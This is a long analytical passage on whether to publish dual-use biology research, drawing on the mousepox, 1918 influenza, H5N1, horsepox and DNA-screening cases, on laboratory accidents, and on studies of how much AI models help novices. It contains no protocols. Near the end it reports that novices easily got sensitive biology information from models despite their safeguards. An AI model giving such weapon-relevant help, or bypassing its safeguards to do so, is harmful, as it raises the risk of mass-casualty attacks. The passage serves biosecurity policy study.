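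Nielsen accepts that the order in which technologies are developed can matter, such as whether a country builds an effective missile shield before or after many countries have long-range missiles. He disagrees with advocates of changing the order about how often anyone will know the right order in time. Ufimtsev's case shows that a reviewer can miss a use even when the work is finished, and fission shows that crucial research can begin before anyone has thought of the danger. Restrictions are therefore most credible late in the process, for experiments that aim for a dangerous result. They offer little protection against a surprise from basic science.

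### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that secrecy hurts defenders most. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whose essay "The Weapon of Openness" Bostrom discusses, held that even a country that cared only about military strength would do better with openness in peacetime, whether or not its rivals were open too. Outside critics find mistakes that insiders miss or hide. Openness also brings in people a vetting committee would not have thought to invite.

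His argument fits a long contest between countries better than a single attack. A country that shares its discoveries can stay ahead if it invents faster than its rivals copy. But a terrorist needs only one weapon that works once, so an old secret may be as useful to him as a new one.

Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade people that a threat is real. Nielsen describes this problem for AI. Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how a catastrophe could happen, but people who fear one hesitate to write that account in case it helps somebody cause the catastrophe. Similarly, a biologist who asks a parliament to fund a defence may be refused if she won't describe the attack it would stop, but describing the attack creates the attention hazard.

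Researchers can brief funders privately and publish only the general class of threat. A government can then buy air filters or broad vaccines without telling the public which virus prompted the purchase. This works less well for defences that need thousands of companies to cooperate, since they will want to know what they are paying to prevent.

### Who decides

Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He quotes Kantrowitz on people inside secret organisations, who gain status from access to deeper secrets and so have a personal reason to believe that publication is dangerous. Researchers have the opposite bias, because they tend to think their own field deserves support. Bostrom suggests that one response would be to bring in outsiders with less at stake.

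Businesses can misuse safety rules as well. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, which Sandberg attributes largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, as summarised by Kaffee and colleagues, warned that groups with narrow interests could exploit laws that forbid scientific research. They also argued that countries rarely agree on bans, and that a vaguely worded law soon falls behind a fast-moving field.

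These objections are stronger against permanent legal bans than against redacting one paper for a year. A review board can include people from outside the field, set an expiry date for each restriction and allow appeals. Righetti and Boulanin recommend that reviewers hear a range of views and make their reasoning transparent.

A board that restricts papers cannot be fully transparent, because a detailed explanation of why a finding is dangerous may reveal the finding. It could let a second, independent group inspect its decisions in private, though a few more people could then leak them. It could also publish how many papers it had restricted, for how long, and how often it had reversed a decision.

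An international board could reduce the unilateralist's curse by binding more laboratories than a national one, but it would also hold more power and be harder to escape if it went wrong. The forum post *Thinking Out Loud* describes how growing risks increase the tension between safety through large institutions and the freedom of decentralised groups. A government that refused to join could still fund the restricted work, and its scientists might then be the only ones able to publish it.

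## What happened when defensive biology research was done and published

Step 3 of the case for shields is that the knowledge behind a defence helps defenders more than attackers. Biology is a good test because researchers since 2001 have published several results that other scientists wanted to keep out of print. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of them. The defensive gains are uneven, and the known harm came from laboratories rather than from the published results.

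### Mousepox and poliovirus

In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control plagues of mice altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not make people ill, but smallpox is a close relative, and readers feared that someone might make a smallpox virus that the vaccine would not stop. Although this was pest-control research, it raised the same argument about publication that defensive researchers have had ever since.

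According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government thought it was safer to publish the paper, mainly because it worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result would be. The paper appeared in full. Critics replied that information about how to manipulate a virus like smallpox could only endanger people. A second group at the same institution said that anyone could have predicted the result, so nobody should have done the experiment.

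This last objection partly weakens the case for secrecy. If specialists could predict the result, a skilled attacker could too, and would have learned less from the paper. But a published experiment confirming the result is more useful to an attacker than a prediction that a few poxvirus experts could have made.

Some experts thought the paper had helped defenders, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. American regulators approved the first such drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. It is hard to know how much the mousepox paper contributed, because after the anthrax letters later in 2001 the US government spent heavily on smallpox defences for reasons unrelated to the paper. Lewis and colleagues think the worst case, a vaccine-resistant smallpox, is so bad that the reasons for disclosure must be unusually strong. They also treat uncertainty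 about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it would do far more harm than overestimating it.

The next dispute began in 2002, when Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at Stony Brook, in New York, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus without a natural sample. The American defence department had helped pay for the work. Selgelid and Weir, who interviewed the three scientists years later, describe the response as international outrage in *Reflections on the synthetic production of poliovirus* (2010).

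*Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, a teaching resource from the Federation of American Scientists, records that the team consulted colleagues informally but had no outside review until it was time to publish. *Science* defended the paper by pointing to its peer review. The journal withheld nothing about the experiment, but it left out a longer discussion of the work's implications for editorial reasons and lack of space. Wimmer thought that discussion would have made the press coverage calmer.

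Wimmer also said that the danger had not been obvious when he conceived the experiment in the 1990s. In the Federation of American Scientists account, he explains that a terrorist could then get nearly any virus by mail order or from nature, so making one seemed ludicrous. The exception was smallpox, which, as far as anyone knows, survives only in two guarded collections.

The paper mattered because it proved that a virus can be recreated after every natural sample is gone, although polio itself would make a poor weapon in a vaccinated population. Health authorities learned that they could not safely stop vaccinating and throw away their vaccine stocks after eradicating a disease. Attackers could learn from the title alone that a virus can be recreated, which makes the finding an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

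### The 1918 influenza virus

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed as many as 50 million people. On 6 October 2005, *Nature* published the last part of the virus's genetic sequence, and a day later *Science* published a study of how the reconstructed live virus affected mice. The work had a defensive purpose. The CDC, the American public-health agency that reconstructed the virus, explains in its Q&A *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Virus* that researchers wanted to know what had made the virus so lethal so that they could design better drugs, vaccines and tests.

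Two internal committees at the CDC approved the experiments in advance. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an outside panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, looked at the papers only after the virus existed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the editors of *Science* had already consulted the heads of the CDC, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and a government biotechnology office, who all favoured publication. At the last minute the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the board see the work too. *The Fear of the Known*, a later account in American Scientist, reports that these late worries nearly stopped publication.

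The board approved the papers unanimously, but it probably could not have stopped their publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he could and would have published regardless of the board's decision, because American policy leaves basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. The earlier consultation was not very independent, because the CDC had done the reconstruction and the National Institutes of Health, which includes the allergy institute, had supported other parts of the research.

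Officials restricted the virus more than the information. Anyone could read the genome, but the CDC had no plans to send out samples and said it would consider hosting scientists who wanted to work with the virus. The government also added the reconstructed virus to its list of controlled agents, so American laboratories must register to hold it.

Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy protested the genome's release in the *New York Times* on 17 October. They called the genome the design of a weapon of mass destruction and compared releasing it to publishing precise plans for an atomic bomb. They thought releasing the genome was worse, because a virus needs no rare materials like plutonium and could kill more people than a bomb. They asked for international agreements to limit such publications, and for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to defend against new viruses.

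The officials responsible, the directors of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the CDC, had defended the research twelve days earlier in a joint statement, *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (Fauci and Gerberding, 2005). They argued that a worldwide ban on such research would be "impossible and counterproductive". A dangerous bird flu was spreading in Asia, and they wanted as many scientists as possible to work on pandemic influenza because the 1918 virus could help them recognise warning signs in it. They added that the techniques were not new and that anyone with the will and the means could already use them. This fairly answers an objection to the techniques, but Kurzweil and Joy objected to publishing the genome, which was new.

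Other people replied to the op-ed the day it appeared, and the journalist Declan McCullagh sent their letters to his mailing list. In *Secrecy vs. openness* (McCullagh, 2005), the law professor Peter Swire argues that many more researchers would use the genome to fight influenza than to spread it. Jonathan Dugan, a scientist at Stanford, writes that secrecy works only if everyone who holds the secret agrees to keep it, and that countries had obtained nuclear weapons despite great efforts to guard the designs.

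Swire's reply resembles Vassar and Freitas's defence of the NanoShield, but the argument is stronger for influenza. The designers of a planetary shield must close nearly every gap, whereas one good vaccine or drug would protect people from a known influenza virus however many attackers had read the paper. Dugan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports Joy's argument at least as much as it weakens it, because the designs leaked but uranium and plutonium are still hard to get.

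The threat was also smaller than the op-ed implied. The CDC reported that the ordinary influenza vaccine gave mice some protection against the 1918 virus, that two types of existing drug worked against similar viruses, and that some people probably still had partial immunity. These partial defences existed before the genome was published, which reduced the direct benefit of the research. The CDC also thought the virus was very unlikely to return from nature, so a better vaccine against it would mostly protect people from a laboratory release or an attack. The case for the research therefore depended on what it taught about other influenza viruses.

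Research on the 1918 influenza virus brought some defensive benefit. Taubenberger (2012), in *Reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus*, points out that one of the main surface proteins of the 2009 pandemic virus resembled that of the 1918 virus closely enough for the immune system to treat them alike. This helps explain why older people, who had been exposed to early descendants of the 1918 virus, often escaped infection in 2009, and it can help governments decide whom to vaccinate first. However, Taubenberger led the effort to sequence the 1918 virus, so he is not a neutral judge of the research's value.

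### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, reported versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US government funded the work. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and which changes health authorities should look for in wild viruses.

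While *Science* and *Nature* had the manuscripts, American officials asked the NSABB for advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. Its chief reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the expected benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse. Paul Keim, the geneticist who chaired the board and had spent much of his career on anthrax, said anthrax was not scary at all in comparison. Fouchier redrafted his paper as the board asked, though he argued that the full findings could save lives.

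The plan lasted about three months. In February 2012, delegates at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva concluded that redaction would not work and that nobody could limit the full details to selected researchers (Scientific American, *The Risks and Benefits of Mutant Flu Studies*, 2012). They had also become more worried about the wild virus, and so about the harm of withholding information from the people studying it. At the end of March, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 for the other (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). *Nature* published its paper in May, and *Science* published the other on 22 June (Science News, *Designer Flu*, 2012).

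The reversal is better evidence that the review came late than that the information was safe. A third of the board still opposed full publication of one paper even after the revisions. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw the manuscript. The American government had no general policy for such research. There was no list of trustworthy laboratories, no organisation to hold the withheld details and no agreed way to decide who needed them. By the time the board tried to set these up, the dispute had made the manuscripts famous, and anyone looking for a dangerous line of research could tell which one worried the experts.

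People still disagree about whether the papers have made anyone safer. Five years later, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, concluded that the expected benefits "have yet to materialize" while the risks remained. This is perhaps too harsh, because the experiments helped laboratories decide which changes to look for in new samples of bird flu. But it is hard to name an outbreak that this stopped or a vaccine that it made available sooner. A virus can also become contagious through changes that nobody has studied, and a laboratory that checks only for known changes would miss it.

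The affair changed how the US government funds such work. In 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 spread between mammals. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, required that the virus could arise through natural evolution. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle because it rules out viruses that somebody has invented.

This condition is a practical version of step 3. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a dangerous virus will emerge naturally in the next century, and that studying it would halve the deaths if it did. The expected benefit of the research is then 0.5 per cent of the deaths the virus would cause if it emerged. If the chance of natural emergence is 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit falls to 0.0005 per cent of those deaths. The risk that the virus escapes from the laboratory, or that someone misuses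 the result, is the same in both cases. Even a tiny risk of escape would outweigh the benefit in the second case.

Fouchier's virus would probably have met the condition, since each of its changes already occurred in some wild strain, though no single strain had all of them. A 2024 policy still required that benefits justify risks but omitted this condition, which Epstein considers a serious gap. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

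### A secret that hid a mistake

Withholding information can also harm defenders. In 2013 researchers reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and said existing antitoxins did not stop it. They asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antidote existed yet.

Lewis and colleagues point out that the lack of an antidote was also a reason to let more laboratories work on one, which few could do without the sequence. Because of the secrecy, errors in the first report went uncorrected until other laboratories received samples of the bacterium that makes the toxin. Their results showed that the toxin was less unusual than it had seemed and that existing antitoxins worked. Keim, who had earlier asked for redaction, wrote in a commentary that scientists have a duty to let others counter a danger,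 and that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal or commercial reasons.

The mistake made the threat look bigger than it was, so the delay probably caused no deaths. If the first report had been right, the same restriction would have delayed the antidote. The potential harm also differed from that in the mousepox case. A toxin does not spread from person to person, and past weapons programmes found toxins hard to distribute, so Lewis and his co-authors put the worst case at a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. They lean towards at least limited disclosure. Giving several laboratories the sequence at the start, under controls, would have let them check the report without making the sequence public.

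### Horsepox

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have vanished from nature, and *PLOS ONE* published the work in January 2018. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, had funded it as a step towards a new smallpox vaccine (Imperiale 2018, *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*). Critics feared that the work would show people how to recreate smallpox itself.

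Noyce and Evans defended the work in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). The scientists thought horsepox might make a safer smallpox vaccine than those in use, because some historical evidence suggests that the first smallpox vaccines came from horses. They had told the WHO about their plans, obtained their university's approvals and commissioned a legal review. Four Canadian federal agencies also evaluated the paper at their request. This was far more review than Wimmer's paper had received.

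The paper's value to defenders was doubtful. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar whose commentary Imperiale published, argued that the project made little scientific or commercial sense. Regulators in Canada and the European Union had already approved a safer smallpox vaccine in 2013, and no regulator had approved a horsepox vaccine by 2025. A cheaper or longer-lasting vaccine would still be worth having, but a project that might slightly improve an existing defence justifies less catastrophic risk than one that provides the first defence.

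Noyce and Evans wrote that the world is full of talented scientists who need no blueprint, and also that the work requires advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. If both are true, their paper helps almost no attackers, because nearly anyone able to use it could have done the work without it. The worry is the exceptions, such as a competent team that learned from the paper that making a virus this large was feasible.

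They also wrote that all attempts to oppose technological advances had failed "over centuries". This is a strong form of step 1, and the long halt in human cloning contradicts it. They preferred to control dangerous viruses rather than knowledge about them. In Canada, for example, possessing smallpox virus is a crime. Such a law gives the police a reason to act before an attack, but only if they find out about the virus.

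The private funding showed a gap in American oversight. Epstein explains that US policies cover government-funded research, and that extending them to private research would take new regulations or a new law. A 2025 article, *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, uses horsepox as its example and reports that the government now supplies less than half of American life-science funding.

### A repair before publication

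In October 2025 *Science* published "Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools", a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 the team had found that AI could redesign known harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

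The researchers treated the finding like a software security flaw. They confidentially told government officials and the developers of the screening programs, spent months helping to write and test a fix, and then published. By then the updated programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the designs the team thought most likely to work.

The paper omits the sensitive data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds them and decides who may see them, with more checks for the more dangerous material. *Science* accepted this arrangement, so vetted scientists can still test the result. The delegates in Geneva in 2012 had thought a similar arrangement impossible for the bird flu papers.

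The two cases differ by thirteen years of preparation and in the kind of defence they needed. The Microsoft team had to reach only a small number of software developers, who could install the repair before attackers learned of the weakness. No comparable repair was possible for H5N1. Vaccine makers need years, and the people who monitor bird flu work in hundreds of laboratories, many of them in countries that would distrust an American list of approved users. Confidential warning, followed by repair and then publication, suits a defence that a few people can fix quickly.

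The repair does nothing at a company that doesn't screen its orders, and some designs still get through. AI tools will change, so developers will have to keep testing. Even so, this case supports step 3 better than the other cases do, because the researchers measured how much the defence improved and left the material most useful to an attacker out of the public paper.

### The anthrax letters

The deadliest known biological attack in recent American history may have been carried out by a man who did not need published research to do it. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. *Dual-use decision making* reports that 22 people were infected and five of them died.

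The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and said he had acted alone. Investigators suggested he had wanted to revive support for his troubled vaccine work.

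No court ever tested this. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request. It found that the spores in the letters were consistent with those in a flask Ivins kept, but that the science alone could not prove where they had come from. The committee did not assess the rest of the case, such as his late nights in the laboratory. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating the wrong man, a former scientist at the same institute, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

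If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the attack, restricting publication would not have prevented it. Managed access would not have helped either, because someone like Ivins would pass the vetting. He had the training, the material and a legitimate reason to work with it. Defensive research requires giving some people all three, and each of them adds a small risk.

A 2007 report in a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the US government had spent or set aside over $40 billion since 2001 to deal with biological weapons, less than 2 per cent of it on prevention. Congress's auditors warned the same year that high-containment laboratories were proliferating.

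This growth could increase the risk of insider attacks. To use invented numbers, if one cleared scientist in 100,000 turned to misuse each year, a programme with 1,000 such scientists would average one insider attack a century, and one with 10,000 would average one a decade. The extra 9,000 might produce excellent vaccines, but those vaccines would have to prevent more harm than the additional attacks caused for the growth to reduce harm overall. Rules that require two people to be present, and inventories that reveal missing material, can reduce the rate of misuse without reducing the research.

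### Accidents

A laboratory can also cause harm that nobody intends. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, became the last person to die of smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that was studying the virus. According to a Hoover Institution report on biosecurity, WHO inspectors had already told the laboratory that its conditions were unsafe, and its staff were hurrying to finish their research before it closed. The virus presumably reached her through an air duct, though nobody proved the route. Doctors first treated her for chickenpox because nobody expected smallpox in a city that had not seen it for years.

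The WHO had spent more than a decade eradicating smallpox, and the last natural case had occurred in Somalia the year before. Then a laboratory that was supposed to help keep the disease away caused a new outbreak. Vaccination and quarantine stopped it almost at once because the vaccine was at hand and many people were still immune, though fewer would be today.

A larger accident may have happened a year earlier. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned and spread around the world, killing hundreds of thousands of people by common estimates. It had hardly changed in more than twenty years, which would be very unusual for a constantly mutating virus unless it had been frozen. Many virologists suspect a vaccine trial or an escape from a laboratory, but nobody has proved either. If a vaccine trial was the cause, a defensive project started the kind of outbreak it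 was meant to prevent.

Well-funded laboratories also make mistakes. Epstein lists three that American federal laboratories reported in 2014. Workers shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and the deadly H5N1 strain contaminated cultures of a milder bird flu. Nobody fell ill, but these laboratories should have had the best procedures in the country.

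The incidents split the scientists who worked on dangerous viruses. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until somebody had objectively measured the risks and compared the work with safer ways to get the same knowledge. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely, and that nobody could weigh the benefits accurately in advance because discoveries are unpredictable. This unpredictability supports caution about the risks as much as confidence about the benefits. The government's funding pause followed in October.

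Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observe in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that over a decade the debate had largely switched from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety. This makes sense because accidents happen often enough to study. The possibility of accidents also means that the decision to publish is only part of the risk. The virus remains in a laboratory freezer even if the paper is redacted, and publishing the paper in full may lead other laboratories to make the virus too.

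### What a clean record can show

No known attack has been based on these papers, but this is only weak evidence for step 3, because few groups are known to have attempted a biological attack. Suppose ten have tried since 2001, and that publication doubles each group's chance of gaining the weapon from 0.01 to 0.02, as in the earlier invented figures. The chance that all ten would fail is then 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, without publication and 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, with it. Since all ten would probably fail either way, their failure hardly helps to decide whether the papers doubled the danger.

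The record provides more evidence about frequent attacks than about rare ones. The next table shows how probable 25 years without an attack would be at different levels of risk, assuming an attack would kill 50 million people, about as many as the 1918 pandemic did.

| Chance of such an attack each year | Chance of 25 years without one | Average deaths per year over the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 5,000,000 |
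| 1% | 78% | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 50,000 |

A quarter-century without incident makes the first row implausible, but it barely helps distinguish the second from the third, although the second is ten times as deadly. Even the third row would be a lot of harm for a paper that only modestly improved monitoring.

People may also have used a paper without anyone finding out. A government that learned something useful from one would not announce it, and the Soviet Union hid an entire weapons programme for most of two decades. A terrorist group that tried to use a paper and failed might also leave no trace.

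There is better evidence that public alarm can influence attackers. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. They also report that Japan developed biological weapons after Western powers renounced them in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, because it concluded that the weapons must be useful. The Japanese programme went on to kill many people in China. Both attackers learned from what their enemies feared and did not need a scientific paper.

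The benefits are nearly as hard to count as the harms. When a vaccine or a monitoring programme prevents an outbreak, nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died. Scientists who defend a paper therefore tend to list benefits it might lead to, while their critics reply that those benefits have not yet appeared. The DNA-screening study avoided this problem because the researchers could run the same designs through the software before and after repairing it. Few defences against a virus can be tested so directly, but researchers could at least record in advance what benefit they expect and by when, so that others could check.

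## How much published knowledge helps an attacker

The calculations so far assume that a published finding doubles an attacker's chance of gaining a weapon. Many scholars of biological weapons would expect a smaller effect, because they think getting instructions is the easy part of making a weapon. Their critics reply that technology is making the hard parts easier, so a paper that helped no attacker when it came out may help one later.

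### Skill and organisation

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not pass on. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which beginners learn by working beside someone experienced. Most techniques have been published for decades, but students may need more than 50 attempts before they can move a small, exact amount of liquid between containers.

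In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a weapons programme's success depends heavily on how its managers organise the work and whether its staff can learn from one another. She interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. In a roundtable on her later book of the same name for ISSF, a forum on international security, scholars called this evidence outstanding.

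According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, her main contrast is between the American programme before 1969 and the secret Soviet programme after 1972. American scientists could share what they learned, which helped them solve technical problems. Soviet managers kept each group's knowledge separate, and creativity suffered. Written procedures were not enough even within the Soviet system. In the 1980s, a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took several years to produce a weapon that scientists at other Soviet sites already knew how to make, although it had those sites' documents and some of their staff.

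The Soviet Union eventually built its weapons, so these barriers only slow down a large state. They matter more to a group that cannot employ tens of thousands of people for two decades.

Ouagrham-Gormley also finds that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge among the people working on it. If a ban drove research underground, as Kurzweil warns, secret laboratories would therefore be bad places to learn difficult biology. Her research makes it more plausible that a ban could cut attackers' chances by the roughly 60 per cent the earlier calculation required, though her interviews cannot measure the size of that reduction.

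### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known test of what a private group can do. It had thousands of followers, plenty of money, its own laboratories and university-trained scientists. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had also tried for years to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, that programme killed nobody. NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes it as the most extensive biological programme by any non-state group to date.

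*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. The cult's rigid hierarchy made the programme easy to start and fund, but it also meant that the science followed the leader's wishes. A small circle of trusted followers did the biological work, which helped keep it secret but left them few colleagues to learn from and no outsiders to point out their mistakes.

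Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said that making biological weapons takes a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a properly trained person could get much further with chemical weapons by following a recipe. Aum's record fits this, since the group succeeded with chemical weapons but failed with biological ones.

Aum is only one case, however. Much of its trouble came from how its leaders ran it, and a better-run group might avoid that. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, one man with years of experience did what Aum, which was rich but lacked that experience, could not. Aum also had only the tools of the early 1990s.

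### Skill that attackers can buy

A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI models and free biological software can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, reports that scientific protocols are widely available online, companies sell synthetic DNA and laboratory work, and chatbots can help coordinate the steps. The experts in the article still think an attack would take a lot of expertise.

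The people an attacker hires for their skills may notice what he is doing, and so may a DNA company when it screens his order. If he uses an AI model that runs on his own computer, no one else is there to notice, so advice from AI may be harder to police than services from a company.

If skill becomes easier to obtain, old publications become more dangerous. Suppose an attacker needs instructions, practical skill, and the organisation and equipment to use them, and the chances of having each are independent. The numbers are again invented.

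| Situation | Instructions | Skill | Organisation and equipment | Chance of gaining the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is rare, finding unpublished | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Skill is rare, finding published | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Skill is easier to get, finding unpublished | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Skill is easier to get, finding published | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Publication doubles the attacker's chance in both pairs of rows, but the increase is one percentage point while skill is rare and four once skill is easier to get. With 100 attempts in a decade and a defence that fails half the time, publication leads to 0.5 extra attacks in the first case and 2 in the second. A journal that weighed the risk correctly while skill was rare could not withdraw the paper once skill became easier to get.

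AI models do well on written tests of laboratory skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, wrote 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, novices with AI help scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own.

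The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study of eight sets of biology tasks. The tasks were done entirely on a computer, with no laboratory work. Some participants had AI models and others had only the internet, and they could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

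### The randomised trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers.

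The participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The researchers gave the participants goals but no methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The trial team, Active Site, warns in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing a result like this. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the low rates it saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

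Smaller steps gave more data. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, they combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, perhaps by wasting time on bad advice, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

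Even if the trial's result applied to real attackers, the interval is too wide to show whether a moderate defence would make up for AI's help. In the earlier example, such a defence failed 35 per cent of the time instead of 50, which would offset a rise in attackers' chances of up to 1.43 times. The trial's estimate happens to be almost the same, but the interval extends far on both sides of it.

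The trial puts an upper limit on how much AI helped novices in mid-2025. Even if AI had made them 2.62 times as likely to finish the core tasks, the share who finished would have risen from 6.6 per cent to only about 17 per cent. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and the materials, advantages an attacker would lack. But an attacker may have more than the trial's eight weeks and may work with others.

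In the internet-only group, five beginners completed the core tasks, and 55 per cent of the group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos evidently convey some of the skill that written protocols cannot, so the barrier is lower than the comparison with an apprenticeship suggests.

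METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most specialists and superforecasters. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk, according to METR. It also says the study covered only one kind of danger, a novice who wants to do laboratory work. A trial of expert teams would be much harder to design.

### Why the trial is out of date

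METR notes that four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. The newest models that participants could use, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available in its last weeks. Several generations have followed, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared, so the evidence about them is indirect.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis of the trial, suggests that the models' mistakes were a larger part of the problem than the trial had implied. It examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. According to the original figures, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which made manual skill look like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right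 method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21.

The 29 may have been the most able participants, so the rest might not have done as well with better advice. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger effect. If they are right, some of the difficulty that people attributed to missing tacit knowledge came from a lack of correct answers, which developers can fix more easily.

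Newer models still have trouble with laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI systems the records from 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They did much better at interpreting past experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The start-up that made the test ran each system only once per task, and the tasks came from drug discovery and genomics.

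Specialists are generally cautious about how much AI helps. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a fairly limited effect on the overall risk, according to a Greek report by enikos.gr on a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change as developers improve models built for biology.

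### What the developers report

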